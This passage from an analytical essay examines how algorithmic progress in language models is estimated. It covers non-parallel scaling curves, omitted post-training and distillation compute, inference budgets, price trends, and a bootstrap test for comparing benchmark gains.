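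The evidence is narrower than the claim because Kearns's main dataset covers only BIG-Bench Hard tasks. The tasks outside the fit therefore don't include a very different kind of test, such as operating a computer. Kearns also notes that the sample is selective, because companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. To estimate gains with Kearns's model, an analyst would first need to replace the number of parameters with training compute.

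## Whether the curves are parallel and the compute figures comparable

Most of these methods describe the difference between two ways of training as one distance along the log-compute axis, which is enough only if the two curves are parallel. They also divide by a training compute figure, which may leave out some of the compute that produced the model's score. Either problem can change a gain more than tenfold.

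### Two lines with different slopes

In an invented example, an old method's score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, a new method's rises by 15, and both score 30% at 10²² FLOP.

| Training compute of the new model (FLOP) | Its score | Compute the old method needs for that score (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 15% | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.32 |
| 10²² | 30% | 10²² | 1 |
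| 10²³ | 45% | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3.2 |
| 10²⁴ | 60% | 10²⁵ | 10 |
| 10²⁵ | 75% | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 32 |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by $10^{15/10-1}$, or about 3.2. Below 10²² FLOP the new method is worse than the old one, so a researcher who tried it only on small models would drop it.

The gain also depends on which model the analyst starts from. Davidson and colleagues would start from the new model, trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. The old method would need ten times as much compute to match it, so the gain is 10. Hernandez and Brown would start from the old model, which scores 50% at 10²⁴ FLOP. The new method reaches 50% with 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the gain is 4.6. The two gains would be equal if the lines were parallel.

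Yearly rates are distorted too. If leading developers use four times as much compute each year, the gain in this example doubles every year, even though neither method has improved.

Different slopes can also make benchmarks disagree. Suppose the two lines describe a general capability that all benchmarks reflect equally well. An easy benchmark can compare only models trained on about 10²³ FLOP, because larger ones get nearly everything right. A hard one can compare only models near 10²⁵ FLOP, because smaller ones score at the floor. The estimated gain would be 3.2 on the easy benchmark and 32 on the hard one, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the new method is much better suited to the hard subject.

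Regressions on release date and the Sloth model both assume parallel curves, so they cannot detect any of this.

### Transformers and LSTMs

The best-known case of unequal slopes is the Transformer and the architecture it displaced, the LSTM, a recurrent network that processes text one token at a time. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both at many sizes on the same web text with the same tokenizer, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. The models were tiny, with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. They estimated that 1.9 points of the loss were irreducible and fitted a power law to the rest:

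$$L_{\text{Transformer}} = 1.9 + 86.2\,C^{-0.093}, \qquad L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067}.$$

To match the loss of a Transformer trained with compute $C$, an LSTM needs compute proportional to $C^{0.093/0.067}$, or about $C^{1.39}$. The Transformer's gain therefore grows as $C^{0.39}$, a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in its compute.

The measurements show the same growth. The gain is 7.9 at the loss a Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 at the lower loss it reaches with roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI quotes figures from before the paper was revised, 6.3 and 26, for the same two levels. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at about 77 at the compute levels typical of 2017.

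#### Changes that kept the curves parallel

Most of the other changes they tested had little effect on the slope. They trained an older-style Transformer that lacked four later improvements, which were to the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Its exponent was 0.089, against 0.093 for the modern version, and the four improvements together were worth a factor of only 1.33. Replacing the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, also left the slope almost unchanged.

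Gundlach and colleagues first measured these improvements one at a time. The product of the separate gains is 3.55, far above the 1.33 they measured for all four together. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the product is 21.7 and the measured gain is 7.9. Davidson and colleagues had suspected that combining techniques would yield less than the product of their separate gains, which is clearly the case in these small models.

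#### Too many parameters for too little text

A gain can also grow with scale because of how a developer divides its compute between parameters and training tokens. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on more parameters. With ten times the compute, a developer following their rule would use 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many tokens. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow about equally, a rule now named after their model, Chinchilla.

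Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla law is correct and calculated how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan's rule. Their formula gives a gain of about 1 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. The two rules give nearly the same result at the scales Kaplan's team tested, so the mistake was hard to notice. For many older models, outsiders don't know which rule the developer followed, so these figures are possible gains, not measured ones.

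When a reference family is trained on too little text, its scores rise too slowly with compute, so gains measured against it grow with the size of the new model. This is true of Google's PaLM, which Davidson and colleagues used for several estimates.

#### Extrapolating to large models

From these pieces, Gundlach and colleagues estimated the total gain over an LSTM at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical compute of a notable model in 2023:

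- 352 from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule;
- 3.7 from switching to the Chinchilla rule;
- 2.6 from everything else, mostly mixture-of-experts models, for which they took a figure of 2 from other papers.

The product is about 3,360, and the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of its logarithm. With 10¹⁶ FLOP, the product would be only about 20. Ho and colleagues' regression on text prediction implies a gain of 22,000 from 2012 to 2023, so the extrapolation explains most of that progress in log terms but falls short by a factor of 6.5.

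The extrapolation spans about eight orders of magnitude in compute. If an LSTM needs 352 × 3.7 times the compute of a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, it needs about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest LSTMs in the experiments used around 10¹⁷.

Small errors in the slopes can change the total a lot over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way and kept the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Revising the fits also changed the figure substantially. Ho's essay gives over 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP, where the current fits would give roughly 7,000.

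The researchers found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, whereas the field spent years learning how to scale Transformers. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve, which would reduce the gain. Ho adds that the dependence on scale might itself change at larger scales, so a slope measured on tiny models might not persist.

#### From loss to benchmark scores

The gain is 7.9 at a loss of 5.3, which is a perplexity of about 200. A model that bad at predicting text would score at chance on GPQA Diamond and about zero on MATH Level 5, so these experiments can't be used to estimate a gain for either benchmark.

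Benchmark-by-benchmark estimates are still informative if models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, as the finding cited in *Small-Scale Experiments* suggests. For any given new model, a better architecture would then give the same compute-equivalent gain on every benchmark. The estimates could differ between benchmarks only if analysts measured the gain at different amounts of compute.

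Changes to the training data could still produce a different gain on each benchmark, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test any. They cite a comparison of web datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, in which most older datasets are within a factor of 3 of each other in training efficiency. The researchers who made that comparison claim a factor of 10 for their own new dataset. Better data might also change the slope of the curves.

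### Gains that appear only at larger scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, distinguish compute-independent improvements, which help about equally at small and large scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help little or even hurt at small scale but help a great deal at large scale. Their examples include rotary position encoding and layer normalisation as compute-independent, and the Transformer and mixture-of-experts models as compute-dependent.

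They tested some of these techniques on models of two sizes using nanoGPT, a small open-source program for training GPT-style models. The compute-independent techniques together gave a gain of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent ones lowered performance in the smaller models and roughly matched the baseline in the larger ones. This is the pattern expected if the curves cross, but the experiments stopped at about the crossing point, so they don't show the large gains that should follow.

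For the Transformer itself, Sanderson and colleagues used published translation results from 2017. The best earlier English-to-German system took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and a Transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a gain of 23. A similar comparison for English-to-French, with a larger Transformer, gives 52. These gains are of the same order of magnitude as the 77 from the LSTM experiments, though they come from a different task and compare the Transformer with different architectures.

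Sanderson and colleagues estimate that mixture-of-experts models give a gain of about 7 that depends on scale, while Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant 2. Training mixture-of-experts and dense models at many sizes with equal care would settle the disagreement, but nobody has yet published that experiment.

### What happens to effective compute

If gains depend on scale, effective compute is no longer a product of two separate numbers. Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven co-authors illustrate this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with two formulas. Write $A$ for the quality of the algorithms, $T$ for training compute and $K$ for capability (they use $C$). The usual assumption is

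$$K = A \times T,$$

and an extreme case of progress that depends on scale is

$$K = \min(A, T) \times T.$$

Suppose $A$ is 1,000 and $T$ is 100, in arbitrary units. Under the usual formula, a tenfold improvement in algorithms makes $K$ ten times as large. Under the extreme formula, it leaves $K$ unchanged, because there is too little compute to make full use of even the old algorithms. A tenfold increase in compute, with $A$ still at 1,000, raises $K$ under the extreme formula from 10,000 to 1,000,000. An analyst who expects compute to contribute a factor of 10 would attribute the other factor of 10 to better algorithms, although the algorithms had not changed.

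The choice of reference causes a similar confusion. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that improve only because developers use more compute each year. Their gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers. A yearly rate therefore needs a named reference method, and it describes future progress poorly if that method is obsolete.

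Cunningham and his co-authors think the LSTM experiments show "conclusively" that the usual formula is wrong. That seems fair for very small models, where the slopes clearly differ, but for current models the claim depends on the long extrapolation.

They also suggest another reading, in which developers found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were increasing scale and looking for them. If compute were limited, researchers might look for improvements to small training runs and find them. Some evidence supports this. In the same paper, they estimate that the training time needed to reach the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5× a year for a model that is tiny by current standards.

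Ho raises a different objection in his essay, that models improved considerably over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain that, and he thinks better data is the more likely cause.

### What the compute figures leave out

As with Phi-2, compute missing from a new model's total inflates all its gains by the same factor and leaves the ratios between them unchanged. Compute missing from the reference models makes gains too low. It can also tilt the reference curve if the larger models in the family are missing a larger share than the smaller ones. The size of the error then varies between benchmarks, because the new model's score matches a different point on the curve for each one.

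#### Post-training

Most public compute figures cover only the main training run. This probably made little difference for the reasoning models of 2024 and early 2025. Ho and Berg assumed that reasoning training added less than 20%, so leaving it out would overstate a gain by a factor of at most 1.2.

The share may now be much larger, but few developers publish it. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that reinforcement learning started from such a small share that developers could increase it 10 or 100 times before total training compute doubled. According to Ho's essay, no existing estimate of algorithmic progress fully captures post-training because public figures are lacking.

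Leaving out post-training compute inflates the yearly rates, because the figures for newer models omit more compute than those for older ones. If post-training compute rose from 5% to 100% of the main run's over two years, the omission would multiply the measured progress by 1.9, or about 1.4× a year.

Counting post-training in full would lower every gain by the same factor, but it would change the conclusion more on some benchmarks than on others. Ho and Berg found that reasoning models scored no better on about a tenth of benchmarks, where the gain is close to 1. If post-training doubled total compute, the gain there would fall to about 0.5, so the developer would have used about twice the compute for the same score. A gain of 20 on competition mathematics would fall to 10, which is still impressive.

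#### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and the small model's compute figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. An early example is DistilBERT, which imitates Google's language model BERT. According to an article Ho quotes in his essay, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute.

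DistilBERT's gain over BERT, its teacher, depends on how much of BERT's training compute is counted toward DistilBERT. If none is counted, the gain is about 33. If all of it is counted, DistilBERT's total is 103% of BERT's compute and the gain is just below 1. If BERT's training compute is divided equally among ten student models, each student's total is 13% of BERT's compute and the gain is 7.7.

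DeepSeek-V3 is a harder case. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 11 over Llama 3.1-405B. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours and Meta reported 30.8 million, and DeepSeek-V3 performed at least as well. They acknowledge that the two companies used different chips and that several algorithms differ at once. But V3 also learned from the output of an earlier version of R1, and its chip-hours presumably leave out the compute that went into that version.

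One can add the teacher's compute to DistilBERT's, but there is no public figure for how much of DeepSeek-V3's training data came from R1 or how much that data helped. Llama may also have had help from other models, which would offset part of the error.

A model trained on another model's output can look extremely efficient on some benchmarks and ordinary on others, because that output can help much more on some than on others. Worked solutions from a reasoning model probably help most on mathematics and science questions, and do little for tests such as recognising where a photograph was taken. Microsoft's Phi-2 may be an example, with a gain of over 200 on a programming test and about 2 on a common-sense test.

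Researchers disagree about whether to include distilled models. Ho and colleagues excluded them from the estimate of algorithmic progress in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. That makes sense for measuring progress at the frontier, because the developer with the strongest model has no stronger one to copy. Including distilled models would count efficiency gains that the leading developer can't use.

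Scher argues that estimates of catch-up should include distilled models. Somebody else has already trained last year's best model, and a company that wants to match it can use its output, so the company needs less compute. Estimates that exclude distilled models would overstate how much compute the company needs.

Each choice fits the question its author asks, but exclusion is difficult. Developers don't always disclose where their training data came from, and text written by other models is now common on the web, so an analyst can remove only the known cases.

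Ho thinks better data, including synthetic data, accounts for much of the measured progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and progress of 10× a year would mean a millionfold gain, which seems too large for the differences in their architecture to explain. But he isn't sure that data explains the rest, since some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

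### Thinking time during the test

Training compute doesn't include the compute a model uses to answer questions. If a new model thinks for longer than the old one, its score and its estimated compute-equivalent gain both rise, as though training had become more efficient. Leaving out post-training compute inflates all of a model's gains equally, but longer thinking raises scores much more on some benchmarks than on others.

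*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) measured how large these differences are. The team, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026, with much larger token budgets than usual. Each model got five attempts at every task with the software telling it whether its answer was correct, and five without that feedback.

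The table gives the average improvement from the usual budget to the larger one. The last column divides this improvement by the number of tenfold increases in the budget to make the benchmarks comparable.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Improvement (points) | Improvement per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
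| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

In the fourth column, TerminalBench looks insensitive to thinking time only because its budget hardly grew. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the limit. Scores on HealthBench barely improved even though its budget grew more than 600-fold.

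Such differences can produce very different gains. If scores rise by 12 points per tenfold increase in training compute, as on GPQA Diamond, an extra 11.7 points from thinking time would look like a compute-equivalent gain of about 9, and an extra 0.3 points like a gain of 1.06.

The individual figures are rough. For FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread between models was almost as large as the average improvement, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. The researchers ran all the models with one fairly simple program, and warn that another might get better results on HealthBench.

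McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models generally make better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the later ones. A tight token limit can therefore understate a newer model's gain, while a generous limit includes gains from compute that the model's training figure leaves out.

Scores also depend on how a model spends its token budget. When the researchers split the same number of tokens between ten separate attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, the success rate rose from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. Two evaluators who both allow ten million tokens per task could therefore report very different scores for the same model.

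#### Ord's argument

In the October 2025 essay that makes the point about post-training, Ord argues that most of the recent improvement comes from thinking for longer. He used the same two models as Ho and Berg, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and also assumed that they differ only in reasoning training. Ho and Berg had attributed about half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking.

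Ord plotted each model's score against the number of tokens it wrote, with tokens on a logarithmic axis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different thinking limits fall close to a straight line. He extended this line back to the length of the older model's answers. The line's height above the older model's score at that point is how much training improved the score at equal length. The rest of the improvement comes from writing up to 30 times as many tokens.

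| Benchmark | Improvement at equal length (points) | Improvement from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

This method corrects a weakness in Ho and Berg's even split, where they credited training with the benefit of the longer answers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes even without extended thinking.

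With Epoch AI's pooled slopes of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute for GPQA Diamond and 17 for MATH Level 5, the total improvement is equivalent to a factor of about 100 in compute on both. At equal output length, the gain is a factor of 5.6 on GPQA Diamond and 2.3 on MATH Level 5. The conversion is crude, because a straight line ignores the ceiling that scores on MATH Level 5 were approaching. But it shows that two benchmarks can give similar gains when one model thinks for longer, and gains that differ by a factor of more than 2 when both models write the same amount.

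Ord's evidence comes from only one pair of models from one company. He notes that if Claude 3.7 Sonnet had other improvements besides reasoning training, the part due to that training would be even smaller, strengthening his conclusion. The division of the gains between training and thinking is also partly a matter of definition, because the older model can't make good use of 30 times as many tokens and reasoning training gave the newer one that ability. In a follow-up, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord accepts that training makes longer reasoning productive, but argues that the improvement at a fixed length is too small to drive progress.

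*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, disputes how far this applies to AI progress in general. It points out that larger tasks naturally take more tokens, just as they take people more hours, and proposes using the term "inference scaling" only when an improvement comes from spending more relative to the cost of a human doing the same work. The distinction matters when comparing short and long tasks. On a fixed benchmark such as GPQA Diamond, the human effort required stays the same, so the improvement between Ord's two models counts as inference scaling unless the price per token fell as fast as the answers grew.

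#### Comparing models at equal budgets

One remedy is to include the token budget in the definition of the gain. With $k$ tokens allowed per question, the gain on benchmark $b$ is the factor $m_b$ that satisfies

$$S^{\text{old}}_b(m_b \times C,\; k) = S^{\text{new}}_b(C,\; k).$$

McFadyen and colleagues similarly recommend comparing generations of models at the same token budget $k$, over a wide range of $k$, since the result may change with it. When $k$ is small, the new model can't use the long reasoning it was trained to do. When $k$ is large, many older models stop after a few hundred tokens and leave most of the budget unused. Few published results include the number of tokens each model used.

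## How far the estimates disagree, and why

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from less than 2× a year to 30,000×. The table gives yearly gains, except in the last two rows, which give one-off gains from particular techniques.

| Study | Benchmark or index | Period | Technique | Central gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | ImageNet at AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | Compute for a fixed score | 1.7 | none given |
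| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss on web text | 2012–2023 | Experiments on small models, extrapolated | 2.2 | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Three text collections | 2012–2023 | Regression on size, data and date | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks on one scale | up to 2025 | Slope within model families | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| The same | The same | up to 2025 | Compute for a fixed capability | 10 | 2 to 400 |
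| The same | The same | up to 2025 | Regression on compute and date | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Scher | Intelligence Index | 2023–2025 | Compute for a fixed score | 16 | 2.1 to 30,000 |
| Davidson and colleagues | Many separate benchmarks | up to 2023 | Bounds and fitted lines | 5 to 20, one-off | 1 to over a million |
| Ho and Berg | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, Mock AIME | 2024–2025 | Shift from a fitted curve | 10, one-off | 1 to 100 |

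The ranges aren't comparable. The range for the 2024 regression is a 95% confidence interval, while Scher's is the spread across score thresholds. The narrow range in the second row applies to somewhat smaller training runs than the central figure. It reflects only a 25% change in the gap between two fitted slopes, with the total gain spread over 11 years.

The central estimates of yearly gain differ by a factor of 12, with halving times ranging from less than three months to 16 months. Most pairs of rows differ in benchmark, period and technique, so the gap between them can't be attributed to any one of these.

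### Comparisons that change one thing at a time

A fair comparison between benchmarks requires the same new model and the same reference family on both. Qwen2-72B's gain over Llama 3.1 is 28 times higher on MATH Level 5 than on GPQA Diamond, or about 7 times higher with steeper reference curves. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ho and Berg found a fourfold difference between Mock AIME and GPQA Diamond. The largest difference is for Phi-2, whose gain over Llama 2 is about 100 times higher on a programming test than on a common-sense test. These are all gains of single models. A yearly rate for each benchmark would average over many models, but so far such rates seem to exist only for prices.

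Score thresholds produce the widest spread in the table, though much of it comes from comparing different periods. Scher's thresholds of 5, 15 and 20 all cover March 2023 to the summer of 2025, and their yearly gains are 16, 11 and 8.6. Thresholds 30, 35 and 40 cover roughly the first nine months of 2025, with yearly gains of 17, 26 and 16. Within each group the highest gain is less than twice the lowest, but this makes the method look slightly more consistent than it is, because neighbouring thresholds share models. A common period doesn't guarantee agreement either, since threshold 45 covers almost the same months as the second group and has a yearly gain of 30,000.

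The 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues rises from 4× a year to 20× when only the reference family changes, from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1. They also repeated the analysis with distilled models included, which let them add Qwen2.5 as a fourth family. Qwen2.5 alone gives 8×, and the average over all four families is 5×, close to the original 6×. Excluding distilled models thus matters much less in this analysis than the choice of family. That choice also affects estimates of one-off gains. DeepSeek-V2's gain on GPQA Diamond is about 3× over Llama 3.1 and about 17× over Llama 3.

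The same study offers the best comparison of techniques, because it applies several of them to one set of capability scores. A slope fitted to all models together gives 2.7× a year, slopes fitted within families give 6×, the threshold method gives 10×, and a regression on compute and date gives 20×. Technique alone changes the estimate sevenfold, though the intervals around the lowest and highest figures nearly meet (1.1 to 6.5 and 7 to 40). Ho and colleagues think the estimates are similar enough to support one another, but the low figure deserves less weight because pooled slopes tend to be too steep.

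By contrast, the gap between the 3× estimate from text prediction and Scher's 16× is weak evidence about technique, because the two studies differ in the skill they test, the years they cover, their treatment of distilled models and their method.

### When similar rates measure different things

Agreement between estimates can mislead too. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that three well-known figures have almost nothing to do with each other, though they look like independent confirmation of each other. The 2024 regression gave a halving time of eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4× a year, which is a halving time of six months. An estimate from falling prices gave about 3× a year, or seven and a half months.

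He objects to the regression because gains from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule grow with compute. If the field had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only enlarged its training runs, the regression would still show progress every year, even though nobody was improving the algorithms. The result would correctly estimate the gain over the LSTM but overstate how fast researchers find better methods.

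Amodei's figure comes from a 2025 essay in which he says AI companies regularly find "compute multipliers", most of them around 1.2× and a few around 10×. Byrnes reckons that, even if progress was slower in earlier years, Amodei's view implies a total of at least 3,000× over seven years. He finds this unbelievable and suspects double counting. For example, Anthropic might use 60% of its chips' peak speed, drop to 40% after buying more chips because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and then get back to 60% through clever engineering. Amodei might call that a 1.5× algorithmic gain. An outsider, who would see only more compute at the usual utilisation, would count the same improvement again by multiplying the two growth rates.

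Whether faster code counts as a compute-equivalent gain depends on how training compute is defined. If it means the number of operations, faster code leaves the gain at 1. But Byrnes is guessing at what Amodei had in mind, and he says he remains confused and has no experience training language models.

He accepts the price figure as a measure of how much cheaper models have become to run, and he thinks the main cause is distillation. As the largest models improve, the small models that imitate them also improve and pass scores that used to require a large model.

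Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, have given a gain of less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. He gets this by allowing up to 3× for mixture-of-experts models, under 1.5× for five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues measured, and another 2× for tricks they left out. He separately counts better data, techniques that let models handle longer texts, and engineering work that makes the same operations run faster.

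To check this, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests that the saving comes from 6× cheaper hardware, 5× better learning algorithms, 2.5× better engineering and 8× better data. Only the 5× and the 8× reduce the number of operations, so the compute-equivalent gain would be about 40, or 1.7× a year. He chose the four factors so that they multiply to 600, and a different split would fit equally well. The example still shows how a 600-fold fall in cost can include a much smaller gain in compute.

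His categories also show how much the estimates depend on definitions. He puts reasoning training among the changes that can't be expressed as efficiency, while Ho and Berg express it as a factor of about 10.

### The evidence from prices

Prices are useful for these estimates because companies publish them, while most keep their training compute secret. In 2025, Ben Cottier and three colleagues at Epoch AI applied the threshold method to the price per million tokens. They took a known model's score on one of six benchmarks, tracked the falling price of models that did at least as well, and fitted a line to the logarithm of the price. The price of reaching a given score fell by 9× to 900× a year. The price of matching GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond fell 40× a year.

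Their published fitted prices make it possible to separate the benchmark's effect from the threshold's. The table shows yearly price falls calculated from those prices. Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers.

| Model that sets the threshold | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023; June version for MATH) | 16 | 40 | 73 | 75 |
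| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 36 | 46 | 160 | 245 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | no figure | 860 | 700 | 180 |

Along each row, where the starting model is the same or nearly so, the fastest fall is 5 to 7 times the slowest. On GPQA Diamond alone, the threshold changes the rate by a factor of more than 20. All three GPQA series end with Microsoft's Phi 4, which cost $0.12 per million tokens in December 2024. They start with GPT-4 at $37.50, GPT-4 Turbo at $15 and GPT-4o at $7.50. The later series started from lower prices but had much less time to reach Phi 4's, only seven months for GPT-4o. The annual rate of 860 comes from extending that steep seven-month fall, in a series of four models, to a full year. Cottier and his colleagues say that the fastest falls are recent and may not last.

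#### Prices per benchmark run

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found slower falls in cost. The study combines Epoch AI's benchmark results with price lists saved by the Internet Archive, covering April 2024 to November 2025. It uses no training runs, unlike the LSTM experiments that Hans Gundlach also led. The researchers calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer. A reasoning model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to run because it writes so many of them.

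They then regressed the logarithm of that cost on time and the logit of the score. Their main sample leaves out any model that an earlier model beat on both score and cost. The table shows how much the price fell per year at a fixed score, with 90% intervals.

| Benchmark | Undominated models | Undominated open-weight models | All open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 1.2 (0.6 to 2.4) |
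| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 2.7 (1.4 to 5.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7 to 32) | too few models | too few models |

This is the source of their headline range of 5× to 10× a year. To isolate algorithmic progress, they used open-weight models, which anyone can download and sell access to, so competition should keep profit margins thin. They also divided by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware, assuming that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year. This left 3.2× a year on GPQA Diamond and 3.3× on AIME.

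The estimate of about 3× depends heavily on which models are in the sample. With all open-weight models included, the hardware-corrected figures are 0.85 on GPQA Diamond, meaning no measurable progress, and 1.9 on AIME. The restricted sample builds some progress into the result, because it drops new models unless they improve on old ones but never drops an old model because a newer one beats it. The threshold method has the same weakness. Gundlach and colleagues defend the restriction on the grounds that buyers choose the cheapest model for the quality they need, and that developers build the other models for other purposes, such as speed. That is a reasonable defence for a study of buyers.

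Their rates also differ between score levels. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31× a year for models in the highest score band and 1.7× a year for those in the lowest. Over the same period, the cost of running the best model at the time rose 3× to 18× a year, as leading models became larger and reasoned for longer.

#### Why price is not training compute

A price includes the seller's margin, the cost of the hardware and the compute needed to produce an answer. Only the last is related to training compute, and that relationship can be positive or negative.

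If a developer follows the Chinchilla rule, training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters $N$, so training compute grows with $N^2$ while the compute for each generated token grows with $N$. A method that cuts the training compute for a given score ninefold would then allow a model one third the size, which costs a third as much to run. A 3× fall in running costs would therefore correspond to a compute-equivalent gain of 9.

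But developers can also deliberately train a small model on far more text than the rule recommends, to make it cheap to run. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that one to two extra orders of magnitude of training compute can save about one order of magnitude of compute when running the model. In that case, prices fall because training compute has risen. For example, Llama 3-8B cost $0.15 per million tokens in April 2024, 400 times less than GPT-3 in 2021, and it beat GPT-3's score on MMLU. Yet Meta used more than twice GPT-3's training compute to build it. Measured by price, this is a large gain, but the threshold method for training compute would not count it as a new record.

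The opposite happened with Scher's two Qwen models, where the newer one needed far less training compute but cost far more to run. For these reasons, I would not use a price trend to check a compute-equivalent gain. Agreement between the two, such as 3× a year from both prices and text prediction, may be a coincidence.

### How to test whether two benchmarks really differ

An analyst who finds a gain of 4 on one benchmark and 12 on another needs an interval for the ratio between them. Write $x_{\text{eq},b}$ for the log compute at which the reference curve for benchmark $b$ reaches the new model's score. The new model's own compute cancels when we divide the two gains:

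$$\log_{10}\frac{m_1}{m_2} = x_{\text{eq},1} - x_{\text{eq},2}.$$

Errors in the new model's compute therefore don't matter, but errors in the reference models' compute and in all the scores do. A bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many randomly altered copies of the data, can carry them through:

1. Collect models that evaluators have tested on both benchmarks, with the same token limits and the same software.
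2. Draw a new set of reference models from the original set, with replacement. Draw whole developer families together, since sister models resemble each other, and keep each model's two scores together.
3. Alter every score at random according to its standard error. Alter each model's compute once, and use that same value for both benchmarks.
4. Refit both reference curves and calculate the ratio $m_1/m_2$.
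5. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the ratios.

If the range excludes 1, the two gains probably differ. If it includes 1, they may still differ, and the width of the range shows by how much. Some copies of the data will produce a flat or falling curve and so no finite gain. The analyst should count these as extreme values, because dropping them would make the range too narrow. With only two or three reference models, it makes no sense to redraw models, so the analyst can only alter the scores and the compute figures.

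To compare yearly rates, the analyst would resample all the models and fit the regression to each benchmark. The ratio of the yearly gains is then $10^{c_1/b_1 - c_2/b_2}$.

In the price study, the price of a given score fell 11.7× a year on AIME and 5.3× on GPQA Diamond, a ratio of 2.2. If the two estimates had independent errors, the published intervals would imply a 90% interval for the ratio of about 0.7 to 6.7. The data are therefore consistent with equal rates, but also with the price falling six times as fast on AIME. For undominated open-weight models the ratio is 1.0, with an interval of about 0.3 to 3.2. The true intervals may be narrower, because the two benchmarks share many models, and a model that is cheap for its score on one is often cheap on the other. Estimating how much narrower would require a joint analysis of both benchmarks.

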